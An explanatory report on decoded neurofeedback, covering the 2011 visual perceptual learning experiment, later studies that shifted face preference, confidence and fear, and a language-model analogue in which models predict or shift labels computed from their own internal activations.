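# Neurofeedback in people and in language models: learning to control brain patterns and internal activations

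## Brain scans, activations and feedback: the basic terms

Neurofeedback is training in which people watch a measurement of their own brain activity, nearly as it happens, and try to change it. The display is usually simple, such as a bar that rises and falls. Joe Kamiya reported one of the earliest experiments in 1962. He recorded brain waves from volunteers who had their eyes closed. From time to time he sounded a tone and asked them whether they were producing alpha waves, one of the brain's regular rhythms, at that moment. At first they were right about half the time, but some of them got better with practice.

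Decoded neurofeedback is a much later variant. Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues introduced it in 2011, when they trained people to produce a visual brain pattern without showing them the image that normally goes with it. The person lies in a brain scanner and sees only a score, which a computer calculates from how closely their current brain activity matches a target the experimenter has chosen. The person usually doesn't know what the target represents. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to language models, the programs behind chatbots, in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*. They gave a model labels computed from its own internal numbers and asked it to predict the labels or to shift the numbers.

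Success is hard to interpret for both people and models. A person may raise the score in a way that has little to do with what the brain pattern represents. A model may predict its labels from the words of the sentence, as an outside observer could, rather than from its internal state. How the score is computed helps explain why these possibilities are hard to rule out.

### What the scanner measures

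Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the activity of nerve cells indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, behaves differently in a magnetic field depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. When cells in one part of the brain become active, they use more glucose and oxygen, and the body sends them more fresh blood than they need. The surplus of oxygen-rich blood slightly changes the magnetic signal from that area. *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback* puts the change at 0.5 to 1.5 per cent in most of the brain and up to 5 per cent in the primary visual cortex, where the cortex first processes visual input.

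The scanner divides the head into small blocks called voxels and gives one signal for each. Cortese, Tanaka and colleagues (2021) published the scans from five decoded neurofeedback studies in *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments*. All five studies used voxels of 3 by 3 by 3.5 millimetres and took a complete image every two seconds. Each image has 64 by 64 by 33 voxels, about 135,000 in all, many of them outside the brain.

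After a brief burst of nerve activity, the blood signal dips a little, peaks five or six seconds later, and takes 12 to 15 seconds to return to its starting level. A score computed from the scan therefore reflects brain activity from some seconds ago, blended with activity just before and after it. The five studies dealt with this by giving one score per attempt. The person spent six seconds trying to raise the score, a stage researchers call induction. The software then took the signal from six seconds later, averaged three successive images, and showed the result.

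The lag's effect on learning is easier to study outside the scanner. In *Self-regulation strategy, feedback timing and hemodynamic properties modulate learning* (Oblak, Lewis-Peacock and Sulzer, 2017), volunteers used two buttons to rotate a striped image toward a hidden target angle, guided by a score from a simulated visual cortex. When the score updated continuously, they found the target fastest if it responded at once, more slowly with a realistic blood response, and slowest with a pure six-second delay. These volunteers only had to vary the angle, whereas someone in a real scanner can vary anything that passes through their mind and has to work out which part of it changed the score several seconds later.

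The signal also changes for reasons unrelated to thought, such as head motion and breathing. If the software doesn't remove these effects, they will affect the score, and a person may end up training their breathing. In *Quality and denoising in real‐time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback*, Heunis, Lamerichs and colleagues (2020) reviewed 128 recent studies and found that fewer than a third reported the standard steps for cleaning the signal in real time, though some of the others may have taken the steps without reporting them. In the five studies above, Cortese and colleagues corrected for head motion and compared the voxel pattern on each trial with the pattern from the first session. On average, fewer than 2 per cent of trials fell below their threshold for a good match. The researchers did not measure heartbeat or breathing.

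### From many voxels to one probability

Older neurofeedback trained coarser signals than brain patterns. With scalp electrodes, the usual target is the strength of a brainwave band at one place on the head. According to Heunis and colleagues, most fMRI neurofeedback studies with volunteers or patients have trained the average signal over a whole region. Others have trained the correlation between two regions.

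Averaging the signal across a brain region discards the differences between voxels, which can carry information. If a region had only two voxels, and one image gave signals of 1 and 3 while another gave 3 and 1, the average would be 2 both times. Training a person to change that average could not teach them to favour one image over the other. The visual cortex simulated by Oblak and colleagues has the same problem on a larger scale. Of its 1,000 voxels, 800 respond alike to stripes at any angle, and each of eight angles has 25 voxels that favour it. About the same number of voxels respond to each angle, so the average hardly changes.

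A decoder is a classifier that works on the pattern. Building one takes a separate scanning session, before any feedback, in which the person does a simple task such as looking at images whose identity the experimenter knows. From these scans the software learns a weight for each voxel. To score a new scan it multiplies each voxel's signal by its weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and converts the sum *s* into a probability:

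p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

This is logistic regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. If the two imaginary voxels have weights of −1 and +1 and the constant is zero, the pattern (1, 3) has a weighted sum of 2 and a probability of 0.88, while (3, 1) has a weighted sum of −2 and a probability of 0.12. Many decoded neurofeedback studies use a "sparse" form, which sets most weights to exactly zero so that the decoder relies on a limited number of voxels.

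The person's only feedback during training is the probability. In the studies that Cortese and colleagues collected, it set the size of a disc on the screen, which in turn set a payment of up to 300 yen per trial. A probability of 0.9 means that the current pattern resembles those the scanner recorded during, for example, red images, but the person may not be seeing red or thinking of it.

### What a language model holds for each token

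A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. For each token, the model holds a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. The list initially represents the token and its position in the text, and the model then modifies it in a series of steps called layers. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Ji-An and colleagues used, has 32 layers. Early layers are near the input and late layers are near the output.

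Each layer works by addition. It takes the current list, computes something from it, and adds the result back on:

new list = old list + attention + MLP

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP term ("multi-layer perceptron", a small neural network) depends only on the current token's list. The running total is called the residual stream. In this report, "activations" means the numbers in the residual stream at a given layer. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next.

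Attention draws on earlier tokens, so the same sentence can produce different activations depending on the text before it. For example, an instruction at the top of a prompt can change the model's activations on a later sentence. Some of the most informative experiments depend on this. Every layer also adds to one shared stream, so a researcher can take a direction from layer 16 and measure activations along it at layer 5 or layer 30.

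### Directions, projections and labels

To get a label from these lists, Ji-An and colleagues first average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of a sentence, which gives one list per sentence. They then choose a direction, a fixed line in the space of activations, and compute a single number, the projection, which measures how far the sentence's list lies along that direction.

Suppose that the lists held only three numbers, and that the mean activations for some sentence were (2, −1, 3). Take the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Multiplying the matching entries and adding gives

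2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6

and 3.6 is the projection. The label comes from comparing it with a threshold, for which the experimenters use the median projection, so that about half of all sentences fall on each side. If the median is 3.0, this sentence has label 1. A sentence with mean activations (4, 5, 0) projects to 2.4 and has label 0. Much of what the model holds drops out on the way: change the −1 in the first sentence to 50 and its projection is still 3.6, because this direction ignores the second entry.

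This arithmetic works with any direction, but the interesting ones come from two procedures. The first is to train a probe, a simple classifier that works like the decoder but takes activations instead of voxels as input. Ji-An and colleagues used logistic regression to separate sentences about moral conduct from sentences about immoral conduct, and the regression weights give the probe direction (the "LR axis" in some papers). The resulting labels mostly match the human judgements used to train the probe, but not always. A sentence that people consider immoral is labelled moral if its activations fall on the moral side of the median.

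Finding principal components requires no human judgements. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most from sentence to sentence. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For a cloud of points shaped like a slightly flattened cigar, the first component runs along its length and the second across its width. A component may not stand for anything a person could name, and most of those that Ji-An and colleagues computed had little or no overlap with their probe direction. By using both probe directions and principal components, an experimenter can test whether a model does better with directions that mean something or with directions along which its activations vary a lot.

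### Learning from a prompt, and text the model did not write

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. This is called in-context learning. A model given a few dozen sentences, each followed by a 0 or a 1, and then a new sentence will often continue with the right digit. In the neurofeedback version, the digits are the labels described above, and nothing else in the prompt indicates which direction they come from. This learning does not last beyond the prompt, whereas neurofeedback in people and animals, as Ji-An and colleagues point out, typically runs over hours or days, which leaves time for lasting changes in the connections between nerve cells.

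A chat model processes a conversation as a sequence of turns, some marked as the user's and some as its own. The marks are part of the text, so an experimenter can insert a prefilled sentence, one written in advance and placed in the model's turn, and the model continues as though it had written the sentence itself. A model that writes its own sentence can change its activations by choosing different words, and prefilling the sentence prevents this.

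### How large is a difference?

Suppose an experimenter asks a model to push its projections up on some trials and down on others. The two averages will differ by some amount, but a gap of 0.6 might be huge along one direction and trivial along another, where projections routinely swing by 20. Cohen's d puts such gaps on a common scale by dividing the difference between the averages by the typical spread within each group:

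d = (average of the "up" trials − average of the "down" trials) / spread

The spread here is the pooled standard deviation. When both sides have the same number of trials, this is the square root of the mean of the two variances. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and the spread is 1.2, then d = 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. With a spread of 0.3, the same gap would give d = 2.

If the scores follow bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen "up" trial scores higher than a randomly chosen "down" trial about 64 per cent of the time at d = 0.5 and about 92 per cent of the time at d = 2, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The estimate of d is also uncertain. With 100 trials on each side and d = 0.5, the formula that Ji-An and colleagues use gives a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.22 to 0.78, so small differences between two values of d could easily be due to chance.

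### The shared loop

Both kinds of experiment run through the same cycle: measure, reduce to one number, show the number, try again.

| Step | Person in a scanner | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Signals from the decoder's voxels | Activations at one layer, averaged over a sentence |
| Reduce to one number | The decoder's probability that the pattern matches the target | The projection onto a direction, cut at the median into 0 or 1 |
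| Show it | The size of a disc, with money attached | A digit in the prompt after the sentence |
| Try again | The next trial, in sessions over several days | The next sentence in the same prompt |

The parallel is weakest in the last row. A person in the scanner tries, sees the result, and adjusts, hundreds of times. In the control experiments of Ji-An and colleagues, the model receives up to 256 labelled sentences, all from a dataset and none written by the model. It then makes a single attempt and gets no score for it.

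## The 2011 experiment that trained a visual pattern without showing it

Practice makes people better at telling similar images apart, an improvement researchers call visual perceptual learning. In 2011 they disagreed about where in the adult brain it takes place. Some studies had linked it to changes in V1 and V2, the first two areas of the cortex to process what the eyes take in, and others to higher areas that help with recognition and decisions. All of these studies looked for brain changes that accompanied better performance, so a change in V1 could have caused the improvement or resulted from a change elsewhere.

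Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation*, wanted to produce the activity in V1 and V2 without the practice. They planned to have people repeat the brain pattern that goes with stripes at one angle, with no stripes on the screen, and then test whether they had become better at recognising those stripes. Ten people each spent one day on a vision test and another in the scanner while the researchers collected data for a decoder. The induction stage lasted five days for four of them and ten days for the other six. On the last day everyone repeated the vision test.

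### The vision test and the decoder

On each trial of the test, the person saw a Gabor patch (a round patch of soft-edged stripes) and reported whether its orientation was 10, 70 or 130 degrees. Stripes look the same after a 180-degree turn, so each of these orientations is 60 degrees from the other two. The researchers mixed the stripes with visual noise at four strengths, which made some patches much harder to judge than others.

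To build the decoder, the researchers scanned each person's V1 and V2 while the person looked at the same three kinds of patch and did a task that kept their attention on the patches. Each orientation appeared 80 times, according to *Response to Comment on "Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback"* (Shibata, Sasaki and colleagues, 2016). The software kept an average of about 239 voxels per person.

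With three orientations the decoder needs three sets of weights, one for each. Every scan therefore yields three weighted sums, and the decoder turns them into three probabilities that add up to 1. For the target orientation:

p(target) = e^(s_target) / (e^(s_10) + e^(s_70) + e^(s_130))

Suppose the target is 10 degrees and the sums for 10, 70 and 130 degrees are 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. Then p is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.22 + 0.61), or about 0.60. If the three sums are equal, p is one third, the chance level. Adding the same amount to all three sums does not change p, so the score goes up only when the evidence for the target grows relative to the other two.

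For each person, the researchers then picked one of the three orientations at random as the target. Because the choice was random, the other two orientations could later serve as a comparison within the same person.

### One induction trial, second by second

A trial started when the point at the centre of the screen turned green, according to *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation*, a web summary with the same title as the paper, published by ATR, the Kyoto institute where the team worked. For about six seconds, the person tried, in the researchers' words, to "somehow regulate activity in the posterior part of the brain". The researchers gave no advice on how to do this, whereas in most earlier fMRI neurofeedback, researchers had suggested a strategy.

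The person then waited about six seconds more for the blood signal to catch up, and the decoder computed the probability of the target orientation from the scans taken during the wait. Roughly twelve seconds after the start, a solid green disc appeared, sized to match that probability, inside a green circle that marked the largest possible size. The disc stayed up for a second or two, and the next trial began after a pause of about six seconds. The six-second wait for the disc comes from the 2011 paper, and the other durations come from the group's later studies, which kept the same basic trial.

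Each trial took about 20 seconds, so the daily maximum of 180 trials took about an hour. Participants who had five days of induction completed 788 trials on average, and those who had ten days completed 1,638.

The researchers promised participants a bonus proportional to the average size of the disc. In the later studies that Cortese and colleagues collected, the bonus could reach 3,000 yen on top of a fixed payment of 8,000 yen. Participants knew that a larger disc meant more money and that the back of the brain was somehow involved. The researchers did not tell them the target orientation, the purpose of the training or what the disc measured.

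### How the pattern and the vision test changed

Participants learned to raise the score. Over the whole induction stage, the average probability of the target orientation was above chance (t(9) = 3.34, P < 0.01). Shibata and colleagues plot the size of the rise but do not state it in their text. Dividing the t value by the square root of ten, the number of participants, gives about 1.06, so the average rise above chance was about as large as the typical spread among participants. This ratio measures how consistent the rise was, but it does not give the size of the rise in percentage points.

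During the first 30 trials of the first day, the average was still around chance, but it was already higher for the day as a whole. A decoder can be biased toward one answer for reasons unrelated to training, such as a difference in the signal between scanning days, but there was no such bias toward the target at the start.

The vision test is the more important result. Accuracy for the target orientation improved significantly at one of the four noise levels, a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 per cent (t(9) = 5.76, P < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons). The other two orientations did not improve significantly. That difference in significance is weak evidence that the effect was specific to the target orientation, but the researchers also tested this directly. The change from the first test to the last depended on the combination of orientation and noise level (F(6, 54) = 2.68, P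 = 0.02). This is reasonable evidence from ten people, though far from overwhelming.

Accuracy has a weakness here. Someone who merely became fonder of answering "70 degrees" would get more of the 70-degree patches right without seeing any better. Sensitivity, written d′, corrects for this. The usual formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Imagine a person who answers "70" on 60 per cent of the 70-degree patches and on 20 per cent of the others. Their d′ is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. If they start to answer "70" more freely, and the two rates go up to 75 and 34 per cent, accuracy on those patches improves but d′ is still about 1.1. In the experiment, d′ for the target orientation did rise at the 6 per cent noise level (t(9) = 5.60, P < 0.001 after correction), so a shift in guessing habits does not explain the gain.

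People who produced the target pattern more strongly also improved more. Across the ten participants, the correlation between the average target probability during induction and the gain in d′ was 0.74. It was 0.87 when the probabilities were summed over all trials instead of averaged. The average is the better measure because the sum also depends on how many trials a person had, and the ten-day group had about twice as many trials and larger gains. But with ten people, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.93.

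Six other people took the two vision tests with no training in between and did not improve significantly, which rules out the tests themselves as the source of the gain. It doesn't rule out other effects of the trained group's experience, which included a week or two in a scanner trying hard to earn money. The usual control for those effects is sham feedback, in which the score on the screen does not depend on the person's own brain activity, but these six people received no feedback. The untrained orientations partly make up for the lack of a sham control. Motivation, practice at concentrating and familiarity with the laboratory should help with all three orientations, and because the researchers chose the target at random, there is no reason these factors would have helped more with it.

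### What the participants thought they were doing

After the last vision test, the researchers asked participants what they thought the size of the disc represented. Nobody's answer was even remotely close. They then explained that the size reflected one of the three orientations and asked each person to pick the one they had trained on. The choices did not differ significantly from chance (χ² = 0.20, P = 0.90).

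If all ten people answered, that statistic is possible only if their choices split four, three and three. So three or four of them picked their own target, which is what blind guessing would give. This rules out clear knowledge of the target but not a vague sense of it, because ten answers make a weak test. If each person had enough of a hunch to be right half the time, four or fewer would still be right in more than a third of such groups.

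Later experiments strengthen the case somewhat. In *Toward a comprehensive understanding of the neural mechanisms of decoded neurofeedback*, Shibata, Lisi and colleagues (2019) reviewed the questionnaires from the group's studies up to that point. Two of the 90 participants said they had occasionally used a strategy related to the target, and the rest described strategies that generally had nothing to do with it.

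Participants may have used a suitable strategy without noticing. The 2019 review considers this highly unlikely, partly because a person who found a method that reliably enlarged the disc should remember it. That is plausible, but it assumes that people notice what works, and the experiment suggests that they can get better at something without being able to describe it. The questionnaire answers would also be consistent with brief mental images of tilted stripes that were too faint for participants to recognize as images.

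### Checking the rest of the brain

The score came only from V1 and V2, but this alone does not show that changes there caused the improvement. Shibata and colleagues give two reasons against the simple alternative that participants learned to turn the whole of V1 and V2 up or down. The decoder's weights were spread almost evenly on either side of zero, so a uniform rise in all the voxels would mostly cancel out in the weighted sum. And during induction some voxels became more active while others became less active. The 2019 review uses a similar argument against breathing as an explanation, because changes in breathing alter the fMRI signal across the brain and are unlikely to produce a fine pattern in one small region.

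Other areas that hold information about orientation are harder to exclude. The researchers looked at the later visual areas V3 and V4, and at two regions further along, the intraparietal sulcus and the lateral prefrontal cortex. If matching activity in one of these areas accompanied the pattern in V1 and V2, that area's activity on a given trial should predict the V1/V2 score on the same trial. They fitted a regression for each area, and none explained as much as 5 per cent of the variation in the score.

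A low figure might mean only that fMRI cannot pick up orientation in those areas. To check, the researchers trained a separate decoder on each area, using the scans from the day people looked at real stripes. Every decoder could tell the three orientations apart better than chance. So fMRI could pick up orientation in these areas, but little of that information matched the V1/V2 score when people tried to enlarge the disc.

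These checks are good but leave a gap. Looking at real stripes produces a strong signal and induction produces a weak one, so a method that works in the first case can miss an effect in the second. Some of the trial-to-trial variation in the score is also measurement noise in the V1 and V2 voxels, which no other area could predict, however closely its activity followed the real pattern. In 2019, Shibata and colleagues conceded that failing to find a significant leak does not show that there was none, and called for a direct statistical comparison between the two situations.

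It is also unclear what activity the participants were producing inside V1 and V2. A voxel covers many nerve cells, and different mixtures of active cells can give the same voxel signal. A high score means that the pattern satisfied the decoder, and a pattern can do that without closely matching the one that real stripes evoke. Oblak and colleagues showed this by simulating the 2011 experiment with a model that learned from the score alone. When the background activity in the simulated cortex was pure noise, the learned pattern correlated at 0.44 with the decoder's weights for the target orientation but at only 0.15 with the true pattern for that orientation. When they mixed random orientation signals into the background, the correlation with the true pattern rose to 0.63.

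Real visual cortex is probably closer to the second case, since animal studies have found traces of visual patterns in its spontaneous activity. The 2011 participants provide weak evidence for the same conclusion. In the 2019 reanalysis, the components of brain activity that mattered most for telling orientations apart accounted for more of the variation on day 10 than on day 1 (one-tailed P = 0.037), but only six people had trained for ten days.

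### What the experiment proves about cause

The 2011 paper concludes that mere repetition of an activity pattern in the adult early visual cortex is sufficient to cause perceptual learning. ATR went further and announced that the work had "settled the debate" over whether these areas can change enough in adults to cause such learning. The evidence supports some of these claims better than others.

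The best-supported conclusion is that the feedback training caused the improvement. The researchers assigned the target angle at random, the improvement was specific to that angle, and people who took only the tests did not improve. A sham group and more participants would have strengthened the evidence, but it is hard to think of an ordinary side effect of the procedure that would improve vision for one randomly chosen angle.

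It is less certain that the pattern in V1 and V2 itself caused the improvement in vision. *Can neurofeedback provide evidence of direct brain-behavior causality?* (Kvamme, Ros and Overgaard, 2022) uses the 2011 claim as one example of causal inference from neurofeedback, and compares the method with magnetic brain stimulation. In stimulation, a researcher applies a pulse from outside and so knows what started the chain of events. In neurofeedback, the person's own brain has to start it, and some earlier activity, Z, may produce the target pattern. A reward that follows the pattern also follows Z, so training strengthens both. If Z improves vision by another route, the experiment would give the same result even though the V1/V2 pattern was only a by-product.

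Z could be attention to a particular angle, for example. The regressions on the other areas count against this to some extent, since such attention should leave a trace in the parietal or prefrontal cortex. They cannot rule out a source outside the areas tested, or one too fine for voxels to show. Kvamme and colleagues still think neurofeedback's strongest current case for causality comes from combining pattern decoding with participants who do not know the target, but they recommend confirming the results with other methods.

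The claim that the lasting change took place inside V1 and V2 is weaker still. Huang (2016), in *Hebbian Plasticity for Improving Perceptual Decisions*, accepts that participants produced the pattern and that their vision improved as a result. But the researchers had fixed the target pattern before training and used the disc to reward participants for reproducing it unchanged. Huang argues that if the pattern in V1 and V2 stayed the same, it cannot explain why performance changed. He suggests that repeating the pattern strengthened the connections from V1 and V2 to later areas such as V3 and V4, which then became better at picking the familiar signal out of the noise. A small simulated network that learned in this way improved only on the repeated pattern, much as the participants had.

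Shibata and colleagues replied that connections within V1 and V2 can strengthen while the overall pattern stays the same, which answers Huang's point about the fixed target. They added that, on his account, V3 and V4 should change together with V1 and V2 from trial to trial, and that they had found no such tendency in their regressions. This is a fair objection, subject to the limits of those regressions. Their other evidence, the correlation between the strength of the induced pattern and the gain in vision, fits both accounts, because on Huang's view, too, a person who produced the pattern more often and more strongly would strengthen the outgoing connections more.

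Huang also asked how anyone could find the right pattern among so many possible ones within 180 attempts, which the 2011 experiment was not designed to answer. The experiment also did not train two groups to change the same region toward opposite targets, a comparison that would control for the scanner, the effort and the money. The researchers made this comparison in later experiments, and moved from stripes to preferences, confidence and fear.

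## Changing face preference, confidence and fear through feedback

Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2016), in *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region*, trained two groups to produce opposite patterns in one region outside the visual cortex, and measured how much people liked certain faces before and after the training.

### Making neutral faces more or less likeable

The region was the cingulate cortex, a long fold on the inner side of each half of the brain. Earlier studies had linked liking and disliking a face to different regions, mostly by looking at each region's average activity. Shibata and colleagues thought that one region might represent both, in different voxel patterns. They compared seven regions in a pilot with three people, and the patterns in the cingulate cortex predicted people's ratings best.

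Thirty other people took part in the main experiment. They rated 400 faces from 1 to 10, and on another day they rated 240 of them again: the 100 they had liked most, the 100 they had liked least and 40 in the middle. For the 24 people who would receive feedback, this second rating took place in the scanner, and the software used the scans to learn weights for about 220 voxels per person. The 2011 decoder gave a probability, but this one estimated a rating:

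estimated rating = weighted sum of the voxel signals + the person's average rating

The researchers then picked 15 of the 40 neutral faces at random for training. Another 15 served as baseline faces, which people did not see during training.

Training took three days. The trials followed the 2011 sequence, except that each began by showing one of the training faces for half a second. For the 12 people in the higher-preference group, disc size was proportional to the estimated rating. For the 12 in the lower-preference group, it was proportional to 11 minus the estimated rating, so an estimate of 3 produced the same size disc as an estimate of 8 did in the higher-preference group. The researchers gave both groups the same instructions and did not mention preference or tell anyone their group. Each person completed nearly 500 trials, or about 32 per face.

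The remaining six people were controls, who saw the same faces on the same schedule outside the scanner. They counted brief dimmings of the central point and saw discs of random size.

Everyone rated the faces again 20 minutes after the last session. The higher-preference group liked the training faces more than before (t(11) = 4.78, P < 0.001) and the lower-preference group liked them less (t(11) = 3.31, P < 0.01). These average shifts were about 1.4 and 1.0 times the standard deviation of the shifts across people (each t value divided by the square root of 12). The controls' ratings did not change significantly (P = 0.52), and none of the three groups changed its ratings of the baseline faces.

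The study included six controls because people often come to like things merely by seeing them repeatedly. That is too few people to rule out a modest effect of this kind, but it could not explain the results, since the two trained groups saw the faces equally often and their ratings moved in opposite directions. Payment cannot explain the results either, because if it made people like the faces that preceded it, the lower-preference group should have liked its faces more. The two groups also earned about the same (P = 0.85), and the size of a person's bonus did not predict how their ratings changed (r = 0.15).

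People whose cingulate patterns moved further during training changed their ratings more. The correlation across the 24 trained people was 0.78, but much of this comes from the two groups being at opposite ends of the scale. Reversing the sign of the lower-preference group's data removes that effect and lowers the correlation to 0.57. A one-point shift in the decoder's estimate went with a change of about one point in liking.

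Average activity in the cingulate cortex did not differ between the groups, so feedback based on that average could not have distinguished the two kinds of training.

### Why training in both directions is a stronger test

The reason for training two groups is a matter of subtraction. Let D stand for everything that changes people's ratings regardless of the direction of training, such as familiarity with the faces, boredom, money or a wish to please the researchers. Let U be the true effect of training upward and L the true effect of training downward. Then

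change after upward training = D + U

change after downward training = D − L

difference between the two = U + L

Comparing a group trained upward with a group trained downward cancels any change that affects both groups equally. Suppose that familiarity raises everyone's ratings by 0.5 and that training moves them by 0.3 in either direction. A researcher who trained people only upward would find a rise of 0.8 and credit all of it to the feedback, while one who trained people only downward would find a rise of 0.2 and conclude that the method had failed. Subtracting the second change from the first gives 0.6, the combined effect of training in the two directions. Researchers who work with language models use the same subtraction when they compare a model's attempts to raise a score with its attempts to lower it.

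The subtraction removes only effects that the two groups share, so it would not remove an effect of mood if the groups' moods differed. For example, cheerful thoughts might enlarge the disc for the higher-preference group and gloomy thoughts might enlarge it for the lower-preference group, and these moods might then change how much people liked the faces. Kvamme and colleagues raised the same kind of problem about the 2011 experiment. In interviews, none of the 24 trained people showed any understanding of what the disc measured, and they could not guess their own group better than chance. This makes a deliberate strategy of this kind unlikely, though a person might drift into a mood without noticing that it enlarged the disc.

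The difference also gives only the sum of U and L. An upward effect of 0.6 with no downward effect would produce the same difference as an effect of 0.3 in each direction. To separate the two effects, researchers need a neutral comparison, which the baseline faces and the six controls provided here.

### Confidence moved in the same ten people

People are usually more confident in judgements that are more accurate, so it is hard to tell whether the brain bases confidence directly on the strength of the perception or works it out separately at a later stage. Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, tried to settle this by changing confidence alone. They trained each person in both directions, up and down, so that people served as their own comparison.

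People watched a cloud of dots, some of which drifted together to the left or right while the rest jumped about at random. They reported the direction and then rated their confidence from 1 (a guess) to 4 (totally sure). The researchers set the proportion of drifting dots for each person so that on most trials they would answer correctly about 75 per cent of the time.

The team used brain scans to train decoders to tell high confidence from low in up to four areas, one in the parietal lobe and three in the side of the prefrontal cortex. They included only trials that the person had answered correctly, because otherwise the decoders might have learned to tell right answers from wrong ones instead of high confidence from low.

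Of the 17 people with usable scans, ten went on to the feedback stage. The others could not or would not return, or their decoders performed too poorly. Each of the ten trained for two consecutive days toward high confidence and two toward low confidence, with at least a week between the pairs. Half trained toward high confidence first, and half toward low. They took a behavioural test outside the scanner before and after each pair of days.

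Confidence rose in nine of ten people after high-confidence training and fell in seven of ten after low-confidence training. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 16 of the 20 changes would be in the trained direction about 0.6 per cent of the time. But this calculation treats 20 results from ten people as independent. It also combines a strong result with a weak one. By chance, nine or more of ten changes would be in the trained direction about 1 per cent of the time, and seven or more about 17 per cent of the time.

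The effects of the first week also carried over into the second. Cortese and colleagues fitted a model with four numbers:

- High-confidence training in the first week raised confidence by 0.37 points, or about 20 per cent.
- Low-confidence training had 35 per cent of that effect, in the opposite direction.
- People kept 83 per cent of the change over the week between the two blocks.
- Training in the second week had only 19 per cent of the effect it had in the first.

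Multiplying these estimates together gives the following changes on the four-point scale:

| Order of training | Change in week 1 | Remaining a week later | Further change in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, then low | +0.37 | +0.31 | −0.02 |
| Low, then high | −0.13 | −0.11 | +0.07 |

The model's estimates are rough. A simpler calculation from the group averages gave almost no loss over the week and a second-week effect of 39 per cent instead of 19. In both, a few hundred trials shifted people's confidence for at least a week, and the second block did much less than the first. Someone who trained upward first would still have been more confident at the end than at the start, even after two days of downward training.

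This carry-over complicates the test for a downward effect. Before testing each direction separately, the researchers divided every second-week change by the second-week ratio, which multiplied both the change and its noise by about two and a half. High-confidence training then had a clear effect (t(9) = 4.39, P < 0.001). Low-confidence training had a P value of 0.047 on a one-sided test, or about 0.09 on a two-sided test.

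Training might have seemed to work better upward than downward because confidence rose in both conditions regardless of training. If practice with the task made everyone 0.12 points more confident in the first week, and training moved them another 0.25 points up or down, the results would be +0.37 and −0.13, as in the table. The experiment had no untrained group to test this. It gives good evidence that the direction of training affected confidence, but much weaker evidence that low-confidence training lowered it below where it would have been without training.

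Accuracy did not change along with confidence. The change in accuracy did not differ reliably between the two kinds of training (F(1, 9) = 0.03, P = 0.87), and neither did the amount of money people earned.

After high-confidence training, people became more confident in their wrong answers, while their confidence in correct answers did not change significantly. The researchers also computed meta-d′, a measure of how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones, and it fell after high-confidence training (P = 0.017). They take this as evidence against the idea that people simply began pressing higher numbers, because that habit should not change meta-d′. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is weak, because meta-d′ did not change after low-confidence training and the difference between the two kinds of training was not significant (P = 0.13).

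Cortese and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment like this cannot fully separate a change in confidence from a change in how people report it. Deliberate misreporting is unlikely, because participants never learned what they were training. When the researchers asked them months later which direction they had trained first, five of the nine who answered were right. Participants said they had enlarged the disc by methods that included counting, focusing on the disc and thinking about food.

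### Rewarding the pattern of a feared image

The most effective treatment for phobias is exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear. It is unpleasant, and many patients quit early. In *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity*, Koizumi, Amano and colleagues (2016) asked whether decoded neurofeedback could reduce a fear without showing the person the feared thing.

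To create the fear, the researchers first showed volunteers vertical stripes in red and in green. Both colours came with an uncomfortable electric shock on 5 of 13 presentations, while a third colour never did. Of 24 volunteers, six showed no measurable fear response and one was too anxious to finish. For each of the remaining 17, the researchers chose red or green as the target and kept the other as the control.

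The team measured fear in two ways. The first was skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly and is a common sign of arousal. The second was activity in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that helps people and animals learn what is dangerous.

A decoder distinguished red stripes from green with 72 per cent accuracy, using activity in V1 and V2, the early visual areas used in the 2011 experiment. Over three days of training, people looked at grey stripes, never the coloured ones, and tried to enlarge the disc. Its size again set their pay, and it now grew with the decoder's probability for the target colour. The aim was for the target pattern to come to predict a reward instead of a shock, a procedure psychologists call counter-conditioning.

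The average probability for the target colour was 50.2 per cent on the first day, which is chance, and slightly higher on the next two, at 58.9 and 57.2 per cent. But each person's score varied widely from trial to trial. The standard deviation averaged 45 points, close to the maximum of 50 for a score between 0 and 100, so the disc must have been nearly full or nearly empty on most trials. Even for someone who never beat chance, the target pattern would therefore have been followed by money, and its absence by very little.

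On the fifth day, the researchers gave everyone four shocks without warning to revive the fear, then showed the coloured stripes without shocks. In the first trials of this test, the target colour produced a smaller rise in skin conductance than the control colour (t(16) = 2.63, P = 0.018) and a smaller amygdala response (t(16) = 2.21, P = 0.042). The differences were about 0.6 and 0.5 times the typical spread between people.

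The control colour serves the same purpose as the opposite group in the preference experiment. Fear normally fades over several days, and the two colours had the same history of shocks, so fading alone should have affected both equally. Because the decoder chose only between red and green, rewarding a person for "more red" also rewarded them for "less green". The roles of the colours were reversed for about half of the participants. However, the design measures only the difference in fear between the colours. Without a group that received sham feedback, it is unclear how much fear either colour would have evoked after four days with no training.

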